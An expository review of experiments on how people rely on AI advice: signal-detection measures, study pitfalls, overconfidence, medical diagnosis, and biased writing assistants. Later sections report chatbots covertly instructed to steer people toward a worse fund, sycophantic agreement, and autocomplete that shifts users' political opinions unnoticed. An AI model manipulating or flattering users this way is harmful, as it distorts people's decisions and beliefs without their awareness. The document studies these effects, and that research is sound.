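| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.90 | 1.85 |
| Evidence threshold, c | 0.70 | 0.25 |
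| Frauds missed, of 140 | 56 | 35 |
| Honest claims called fraud, of 300 | 15 | 36 |
| Total errors | 71 | 71 |

Accuracy is 83.9% in both columns, so reporting only accuracy would hide the AI's effect. With the AI, the readers are about as good as before at telling frauds from honest claims, but they need less evidence to say "fraud". They catch 21 more frauds and wrongly accuse 21 more honest customers. The company needs to know about this exchange to decide whether it is acceptable. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found that real participants also had lower thresholds with recommendations, with no significant difference in accuracy.

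Berger and colleagues apply the same theory to the advice, counting a hit when a person follows the AI and it is right, and a false alarm when the person follows it and it is wrong. The person in the 200 cases has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.60, so d′ is 0.59 and c is −0.55. The average rates in their datasets, 0.34 and 0.20, give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. The person in the example and the real participants are both poor at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but the person in the example accepts advice readily, while the participants resisted it.

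*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so there is no sign that they helped people spot errors. When an AI is right more often than it is wrong, anything that makes people follow it more can raise average appropriate reliance.

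The formulas fail if a participant has no false alarms or no misses, because Z of 0 or 1 is infinite. This happens easily when each person sees only 10 or 20 cases. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of cases. With no false alarms in 10 honest claims, the false-alarm rate then becomes 0.5/11, or about 0.045. The formulas also assume that suspicion varies equally for frauds and honest claims, so a difference as small as 1.90 versus 1.85 means little.

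### How a study can mislead

Telling participants something false about the AI's accuracy changes how their behaviour should be interpreted, as it did in Rastogi and colleagues' experiments. To study the effect of false claims, a researcher needs to compare them with true ones. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) used two simulated AIs for science questions, one whose displayed confidence matched its accuracy and one that was overconfident. They revealed the correct answer after every question, so participants could discover the overconfidence for themselves.

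Planting too many errors causes a different problem, but researchers have a good reason to plant some. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the person will be right and the AI wrong in only about four cases in 100. Schemmer and colleagues trained an AI that was 86% accurate, then selected test cases so that it was right on exactly half of them.

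A test like that can reverse the conclusion about whether human review helps. If the person with rates of 0.80 and 0.40 faces 100 disagreements and the AI is right in 50, they get 40 + 20 = 60 right answers. Accepting everything would give 50, so the person seems to be a valuable check on the AI. In the 200 cases, where the AI was right in 50 of the 70 disagreements, the same rates gave 48 right answers, compared with 50 for accepting everything.

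Researchers can partly correct for an unrealistic error rate by applying the measured rates of reliance to the mix of cases that users meet in practice. But people who see the AI fail in half the cases have good reason to become suspicious of it, and people who rarely see it fail may check less. The surest remedy is to run at least one group with a realistic error rate, though that takes many more cases.

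Unequal dropout can produce a difference between groups even when the interface has no effect. Suppose each of two groups starts with 50 careful people who are right 80% of the time and 50 careless people who are right 60% of the time. One group uses an interface that asks tiresome questions, and 30 of its careless members give up. Average accuracy among those who remain is 74.3%, compared with 70% in the other group, although the questions improved nobody's answers. Of the 24 radiologists whom Fogliato and colleagues first selected, 11 finished in the group that saw the AI at once and eight in the group that answered first. Those numbers are too small to show that the procedure caused people to drop out, but they make the comparison less reliable. A study should report how many people started and finished in each group, and measure skill before assigning anyone to a group so that readers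 can compare those who stayed.

The participants may also differ from the eventual users. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often online workers doing a task outside their own field.

Trust questionnaires are easier to run than decision tasks, but they don't directly measure how much people rely on advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), explaining about 18% of the variation. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from an AI, though the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance.

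Trust is still worth recording because it can help explain behaviour. Srinivasan and Thomason asked doctors to rate their trust in an AI after each diagnosis. When trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. An average trust score for the group would hide both the over-reliance and the under-reliance.

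### When the advice comes in a conversation

The two-answer procedure requires the advice to arrive at a definite moment. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a conversation with a chatbot may not have one. The manager might ask about the error logs, receive three possible causes, dismiss one and ask more about another. When the AI then gives a repair time, it has already influenced which causes the manager is considering.

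They suggest tracking what people adopt from turn to turn and whether they check the AI's sources. They also propose judging reliance by its outcome, so that a person over-relies if they rely on the AI and don't achieve what they wanted. This makes it possible to study tasks without a correct answer, but it counts bad luck as over-reliance, such as when a manager sensibly follows a good estimate and the repair still overruns.

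A simpler option is to treat the whole conversation as the advice. The manager writes down an estimate and the reasons for it before opening the chat and again after closing it. The researcher can also plant a false claim in the AI's replies, such as a wrong date for the last backup, and check whether it appears among the manager's reasons. This shows how far the estimate moved and whether the manager caught the error, but not which reply changed the manager's mind.

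## What an AI answer does to a decision

A manager who doesn't know how long a database will be down can say so, and colleagues can plan for several outcomes. If an AI assistant offers an estimate, the manager is less likely to admit not knowing, even if the estimate is wrong. In experiments, people who see wrong AI answers make more mistakes and often feel more confident, while right answers usually help.

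### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone received the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people seldom describe online, so that a language model would probably get them wrong. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always gave wrong answers.

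In the first experiment, some participants could send each question to the AI before answering. They declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people without the AI. The AI failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so in the second experiment the researchers showed stored answers from it instead. Participants with the AI's answers declined 3% of the questions, compared with 44% for those without them.

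The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing. In the fourth experiment, participants had to request the AI's answer, and in the fifth it appeared automatically:

| Experiment and group | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
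| Fourth, no AI | 31.7% | 27.8% | 40.5% |
| Fourth, AI on request | 1.7% | 10.5% | 87.8% |
| Fourth, no AI, paid for accuracy | 40.7% | 26.9% | 32.4% |
| Fourth, AI on request, paid for accuracy | 7.8% | 16.0% | 76.2% |
| Fifth, no AI | 34.5% | 27.1% | 38.4% |
| Fifth, AI displayed | 1.2% | 7.2% | 91.6% |
| Fifth, no AI, paid for accuracy | 39.3% | 27.1% | 33.6% |
| Fifth, AI displayed, paid for accuracy | 7.1% | 14.3% | 78.6% |

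Showing the AI's answer automatically had much the same effect as offering it on request. But unpaid participants who had to request the answer did so for more than five of the six questions on average, so they saw nearly as many AI answers as participants who were shown every one.

The share of right answers also fell when people had the AI, so some people must have used it to replace answers they would have got right alone, not only to fill gaps in their knowledge. Two of the 18 stored AI answers, a green turtle and a white football kit, match answers that the researchers accepted as right. Someone who copied every AI answer would have scored about 11%, and unpaid participants with the AI scored between 7% and 11% in the last three experiments.

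Only the third experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among unpaid participants, confidence averaged 30 without the AI and 76 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the amount of evidence people need before they respond, but the confidence ratings allow a simpler explanation. The payment rule made answering worthwhile whenever a person thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. Paid participants with the AI rated their confidence at 74 on average, so they had good reason to answer most questions. They may have needed as much evidence as before and believed the AI had provided it. If so, telling them how often the AI fails on such questions would help more than urging them to be cautious.

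### How much wrong advice costs

Over-reliance is easy to see when an AI is almost always wrong. If people with the AI do worse than people without it, the experimenter knows they followed bad advice and can measure how many fewer right answers they gave as a result.

Such a design can't show that people were unreasonable to follow the advice. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was unreliable. Collins's objection to the student-prediction experiments applies here too. Participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to make the AI fail, and most AI answers they had seen elsewhere may well have been right. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on one question but were often right on the others. If people used an assistant that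 accurate, answering "I don't know" less often would mostly be a benefit.

The study's design also can't show how well people tell good advice from bad, because a participant who rejected everything the AI said would look like an ideal user. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that people might decline to answer more or less often if the AI were usually right.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, that used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. It had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short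 explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot, which they consulted on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The table gives accuracy on all puzzles, including those for which people didn't open the chat. The third experiment, with 450 people, also tested the effect of payment and feedback:

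| Experiment and group | Alone | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80% figure overstates the harm done by wrong advice. People answering alone were wrong more than half the time, and many of those who accepted a tempting wrong answer would probably have thought of it themselves. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

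Correct advice raised people's accuracy more than wrong advice lowered it. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it got about 51% of the puzzles right, five percentage points more than people working alone. If they had followed its advice at the same rates, even a chatbot that was right only 36% of the time would have left them as accurate as people working alone. Shaw and Nave's results are therefore evidence that people over-relied on the chatbot on individual puzzles, but not that relying on it made them worse off overall.

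Shaw and Nave call the behaviour *cognitive surrender*, defined as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Their experiments recorded people's answers and confidence, but not how carefully they thought, so someone who read the chatbot's explanation closely and found it convincing would count as having surrendered. More worryingly, people with the chatbot averaged 77% confidence, compared with 65% for people alone, and their confidence did not fall significantly as they encountered more wrong answers.

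### Payment, feedback and time pressure

Payment made people rely somewhat less on the AI's answers to the film questions. In the fourth experiment, people requested an average of 4.5 answers out of six when paid, down from 5.3. Accuracy with the AI rose in both of the last two experiments. But under the payment rule, the paid group with the AI in the fourth experiment would still have lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the paid group without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would do less to encourage "I don't know" when the AI was available, but they found no significant difference.

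Shaw and Nave paid one group of participants 20 cents and gave them an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. When these participants consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%, so they didn't show the trade-off Collins noticed between rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice. The design can't separate the effects of payment and feedback.

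Payment and feedback also raised accuracy on puzzles that people solved alone, from 42.4% to 64.2%, so some of the improvement had nothing to do with the AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points compared with working alone when people had no payment or feedback, and by about 19 points when they had both. These figures are rough because each person solved only one puzzle alone, but they provide no evidence that payment and feedback reduce the loss from wrong advice.

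Rushing people made them less accurate whether the AI was right or wrong. In the second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit cut accuracy on puzzles without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, the limit cut accuracy from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. People were about 60 points more accurate when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong, with or without the limit. These people had chosen to use the chatbot, so they may differ in other ways from those who didn't. Still, an AI assistant could help people in a hurry a great deal or do them serious harm, depending on whether it is right.

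### Biases that outlast the advice

An AI can also influence judgements that people make before they see its answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* by Glickman and Sharot (2024), participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but an initial group of 50 people judged 53% of all the sets to be sad. An AI trained on that group's answers classified 65% of new sets as sad.

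The AI exaggerated the bias because its training answers were inconsistent. A system that can't predict individual answers well can improve its score by leaning towards the more common answer. To check this, the researchers trained the AI on correct answers with a 3-point bias towards "sad", and it reproduced the bias without enlarging it. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it classified every set as sad.

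A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets each and could change each answer after seeing the AI's. They changed their answer in 32.7% of the cases where the AI disagreed, compared with 11.3% for people who saw another person's answers. Much of that difference came from the label. Participants changed their answer in 31.8% of disagreements when a person's answers were labelled as an AI's, but in only 16.8% when an AI's answers were labelled as a person's.

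The participants' first answers also shifted. Before using the AI, they called 49.9% of the sets of faces sad. In the last block with the AI, 61.4% of their first answers were "sad", although they gave each one before seeing the AI's answer for that set. People who knowingly worked with other people showed no such shift.

The two-answer procedure compares a person's answers before and after they see the AI's suggestion. After many trials with a biased AI, the first answer already reflects its influence, so the comparison misses part of the effect. Using a separate group that never sees the AI as the comparison avoids this problem.

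The same kind of learning can help people. In another task, 120 participants estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about two. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but on the researchers' measures both had influenced them equally. Asking users is therefore a poor way to find out whether an assistant has passed on a bias to them.

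Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. White men made up 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing some of these pictures, participants became more likely to choose a White man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. A control group that saw abstract patterns did not.

### Advice with a slant

An assistant may also mislead people because its owner has told it to promote something. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked participants to choose between two funds that tracked the same fictional index but charged different fees. One had a lower commission on each purchase, and the other had a lower management fee at the end. For a given history of the index, the final payout is proportional to:

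(amount paid in each period − commission) × (1 − management fee)

Suppose fund A charges $1 per purchase and 4% at the end, while fund B charges $4 and 2%. For someone who pays in $100 each period, each payment is worth $95.04 after fees in A (99 × 0.96) and $94.08 in B (96 × 0.98), before any change in the index. A is better however the index performs. For someone who pays in $200, B is better. So the choice has a correct answer, but it is hard to see at a glance.

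The researchers instructed a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. When it promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing that fund was 23.6 percentage points higher than among people without advice. When it promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better fund was 29.3 points lower than among people without advice. Changing which fund the chatbot was told to promote therefore shifted the share choosing the better fund by about 53 points.

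In another version, the chatbot belonged to the participant's bank, and participants knew that the bank had a financial interest in their choice. The chatbot's influence was about the same. A company that relies on a disclosure notice to protect customers from a biased assistant should test whether the notice works.

The chatbot was also more persuasive than human advisers, who were participants paid a commission if the investor chose the fund they had to promote. The bank's chatbot raised the share of good choices by 9.9 percentage points more than these advisers did when promoting the better fund, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. The difference was smaller, but remained, when the advice came from people who said they worked as financial advisers.

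Ordinary chatbots are instead slanted towards agreeing with the user. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, and many expect it to push people further towards what they already favour. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,500 people and 30 tasks, including dividing money between investments, giving to a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either directly or after chatting with an AI.

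The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet the chats moved people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the chats would drive these people further apart.

This is probably because the AI also told people things they hadn't considered. On tasks with a correct answer, chatting with it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. When the researchers told the AI to be more sycophantic, the moderating effect shrank, and choices no longer differed significantly from those of people who had no chat. Participants also found that version less useful and less enjoyable, so making an assistant more flattering wouldn't necessarily please its users.

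Opposed groups can move closer together without making better choices, because an AI could pull everyone towards its own answer. The gain in accuracy suggests that some of the movement was sensible, but accuracy can't be checked on questions of taste or values, such as how much to give to a stranger. Participants became more confident in those choices too, by about the same amount as on tasks with a correct answer.

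### Whether expertise protects people

Doctors should be better at spotting bad advice than online participants judging film props, because they know their subject far better. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with links to its sources and could revise their own. The AI made some mistakes, none of them planted by the researchers.

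The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers. They adopted the AI's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own 65% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong. Overall they followed the AI too little, since accepting all of its answers would have given an accuracy of 87.5%.

The cited sources strongly affected whom the physicians believed:

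| | Physician saw support in a source | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's right answer after being wrong | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 34.8% | 92.0% |

It was reasonable for physicians to look for supporting sources, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated them thought the sources supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the researchers didn't control which answers seemed well supported, so physicians who already found an answer plausible may have read its sources more generously.

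A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

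Doctors who received error-free recommendations named the right diagnosis as their first choice 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those who received the flawed set. The two groups scored 84.9% and 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning. The flawed set still gave sound advice on three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap in correct diagnoses on the three cases with flawed advice was about 29 points.

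The training didn't make the doctors immune to flawed recommendations, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it's unclear whether the doctors given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have alone.

Experience seems to offer more protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

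| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to rate the mammogram correctly, but they still rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly.

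Explanations may not protect people from bad AI recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm.

Experts may also have less to gain from an assistant. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors identify rare blood diseases but did not improve specialists' results. A hospital that tests an assistant only on junior doctors could therefore overestimate both how much it would help specialists and how badly its errors would mislead them.

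## What inline suggestions do to a writer's text and opinions

In experiments with biased assistants, inline suggestions changed what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards, although people could ignore a suggestion and keep typing. Even those who accepted none of the AI's words shifted their opinions.

### An assistant with a view on social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues ran the first large test in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a question on a mock Reddit page, in at least five sentences, about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested continuations about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing. For half of these people, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and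 for the other half that it is bad.

To measure the opinions in the text, the researchers had 500 other people label whether the writer of each sentence argued that social media is good, bad, both or neither. People writing without the AI argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. The favourable assistant made people about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and the critical one about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. These estimates come from logistic regression, so "twice as likely" probably refers to odds. Doubling the odds would raise 28% to about 44%, not to 56%.

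Some participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, but haste seems to explain only part of the effect. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the assistant moved the text by 0.38 points for people who wrote for less than 160 seconds and by 0.20 points for people who took four to six minutes. Participants typed most of their sentences (63%) without accepting any suggested text, and only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the AI.

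The participants' opinions shifted less than their text did. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used an assistant whose suggestions favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Each assistant shifted survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations and the text by about 0.5. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that some people posted opinions stronger than the ones they held.

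Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant's suggestions said they were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. About a third of the participants who agreed with the suggestions thought the assistant had affected their argument, as did about a fifth of those who disagreed.

Participants' memories may also have misled them. The researchers didn't ask for their opinions before the task, to avoid committing them to a position. At the end, they asked participants what they had thought beforehand. The randomly assigned groups should have given similar answers, but their recollections also differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on which assistant they had used. Someone who misremembers their old opinion as closer to their new one will have trouble noticing that it changed.

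### Stronger evidence on political topics

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group had an assistant based on GPT-3.5, which suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A second group wrote without help. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but got no suggestions while writing. All three groups then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics.

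The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The assistant used GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The researchers had recorded each participant's opinion weeks earlier, so they didn't have to rely on anyone's memory.

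Participants answered on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 meaning "not sure". Those who used the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote without it. An average shift that size could mean that about half the group moved one step, for example from "not sure" to the next answer. In the second experiment, the control group's opinions did not change.

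The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list of the same AI's arguments. This is the study's most important comparison because it shows that the arguments alone can't account for the whole shift, though it doesn't show exactly what made the difference. People could skim the list and forget it, whereas the suggestions appeared one at a time while they were working out what to say.

In the first experiment, about 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. Comparing them with the whole control group could be misleading because they weren't a random group. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with the assistant, so those who accepted none were probably more opposed to the AI's position than average to begin with. That would make the shift harder to detect.

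As in the earlier study, most people didn't notice the bias. About three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed that it had influenced their thinking.

### Why warnings may have failed

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others right after they finished. Neither warning reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. With 1,097 people divided among several groups, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but a notice is unlikely to solve the problem.

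Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work because similar ones help people resist misinformation. False claims are easier to guard against because readers can doubt them or look them up. But the suggestion about the death penalty is an ordinary argument that many people sincerely make, so even a writer warned of the assistant's bias may see nothing wrong with it. A fair argument can be part of a biased selection, and the writer doesn't see the arguments the assistant left out. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might have to appear beside the suggestions as people read them.

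A change of opinion isn't necessarily over-reliance, because these questions have no agreed answer and someone who reads a good argument for standardised testing may be right to view it more favourably. But the direction of the shift depended on how the researchers had set up the assistant. In the social media experiment, one assistant moved people one way and the other moved similar people the opposite way. Whoever configures a writing assistant could therefore influence its users' opinions on a public question without their noticing.

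### Reactive writing

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens while people write with a biased assistant. Nineteen people from the US and UK used one to write about social media. Each then watched a replay of the session with an interviewer, who paused it at moments such as when a suggestion appeared and asked what they had been thinking. The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 social media experiment. Because that analysis takes a closer look at existing data, it doesn't independently confirm the earlier result.

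They call the process *reactive writing* and describe three steps. First, the suggestion takes over the writer's attention. People normally begin by pausing to search their memory for something to say, but the pause triggers a suggestion. One participant was still framing a sentence in their head when the suggestion appeared. Another, a trained writer, typed quickly to keep the assistant from interrupting. Once the suggestion appears, the writer considers whether they agree with it instead of working out what they think about the topic.

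Second, the writer decides whether to keep the suggestion, often by a low standard. Participants accepted text because it was well phrased or didn't contradict anything they meant to say. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Some paid less attention as they went on. One read the first few suggestions in full, then began accepting them without reading to the end.

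Third, the writer makes the suggestion their own by changing a few words or adding an example from their life. One participant accepted a sentence about how social media connects people around the world, found it too generic, and went on to illustrate the AI's point with their own experience.

The same steps apply to the budget email. The suggested praise appears while the writer pauses to think about how to bring up the costs, and they accept it because it isn't exactly false.

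A suggestion can influence a writer who rejects it. Two participants who disagreed with the assistant wrote counterarguments to its points, so the assistant still affected what they wrote about. This could help explain why opinions shifted among people who accepted no text, although arguing against a point might equally strengthen someone's original view.

Participants generally felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. But they could judge only the ideas the assistant offered, and they had less time to come up with others. Being able to edit also protects people only if they do it, and in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), a study of complete AI paragraphs, writers edited the text only 23% of the time.

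Reading suggestions also takes up much of the time they save. In the 1,291 sessions, people with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues calculated that people writing alone paused long enough that suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds, so those with the assistant probably spent about 40 extra seconds reading and judging its text.

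### Topics that spread beyond the accepted text

If suggestions prompt ideas as well as supplying words, their topics should also appear in sentences that people type themselves. Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as bullying, loneliness and keeping in touch with family, then compared how often the AI suggested a topic with how much people wrote about it. They repeated the analysis after removing all the text that people had accepted from the AI:

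| Association with the AI's suggestions | All text | Only text people typed themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in how much people wrote on each topic that suggestion frequency explains | 85% | 51% |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.4 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing on a topic after at least one suggestion about it, compared with none | 4.0 times | 1.65 times |

The association is weaker when the accepted text is excluded, but it doesn't disappear. For each suggestion about a topic, people typed roughly two more words on it themselves.

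Part of this association must come from writers influencing the suggestions. The assistant continued whatever the writer had typed, so someone already writing about addiction would have received more suggestions about addiction. Some topics are also obvious for both people and an AI to raise when discussing social media.

Comparing the groups avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections and family. Both groups also covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone. These differences must be due to the assistants, but the comparison includes suggested text that people accepted. A stronger test of reactive writing would compare only the text people typed themselves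 across the groups.

The interviews make it plausible that suggestions lead people to new topics. One participant said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. This can help a writer who is short of ideas, and several participants were glad of it, but it is a drawback for someone who had a different point to make and lost track of it.

### Why opinions move

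Reactive writing explains how the AI's ideas get into the text, but not why people still hold them when they answer a survey later. One explanation is self-persuasion, in which people come to believe what they have written. Dolan gives three versions from Williams-Ceci. Someone who has written that the death penalty should be illegal may change their opinion to avoid the discomfort of contradicting themselves. They may infer their opinion from what they wrote, as an observer would. Or the arguments they wrote may be the ones that come to mind when they answer the survey.

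The last version closely resembles selective accessibility, Strack and Mussweiler's explanation of anchoring, and suggests the same remedy of thinking first. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so he can be sure the initial idea was his. The experiments didn't test whether this prevents the shift.

A second explanation is that the assistant may have given participants arguments for standardised testing that they had never considered and found convincing. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole shift, partly because the assistant affected people's text from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually. That is weak evidence, because the assistant could present an argument at the first pause, and what someone writes in their first sentence doesn't show what they have come to believe. The comparison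 with the list of arguments is better evidence that new information explains at most part of the shift.

A third possibility is that people follow what they see as a social norm. They may read a suggestion as the sort of thing people usually say, or feel some pressure to agree with the assistant as they would with a human co-author. Jakesch and colleagues point out that most participants thought the assistant was knowledgeable, even when it disagreed with them. But that belief could equally have made the assistant's arguments more persuasive, without any social norm being involved. Participants' comments also gave no sign that they felt obliged to agree with it.

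The failure of the warnings is some evidence against the second and third explanations, because people who know that an assistant is biased have less reason to trust its arguments or to treat its suggestions as a sign of what most people think. A warning might do less to prevent self-persuasion, because by the time of the survey the arguments are in the writer's own essay. However, warned participants may not have believed that the bias mattered, and Williams-Ceci says the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.

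Deliberate efforts to please the researchers are unlikely to explain much of the shift in participants' opinions. When Jakesch and colleagues asked people what they thought the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. The later experiments hid the key question among unrelated ones.

### How far the results reach

The researchers deliberately made these assistants one-sided. In the social media experiment, 86% of the complete sentences the AI suggested supported its assigned view. An ordinary assistant would rarely favor one side so consistently, so these experiments show what a biased assistant can do rather than what is typical. The experiments also used older models: GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models write better, which could make their suggestions more persuasive, but their developers may have made them more even-handed.

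The length and timing of suggestions also matter. The assistants in these experiments proposed long phrases or whole sentences, and the one in the social media study appeared only after a pause. Many everyday tools offer a few words almost at once, and people typing quickly may barely see them. Keyboard suggestions of single words can also convey much less of an argument than longer suggestions can.

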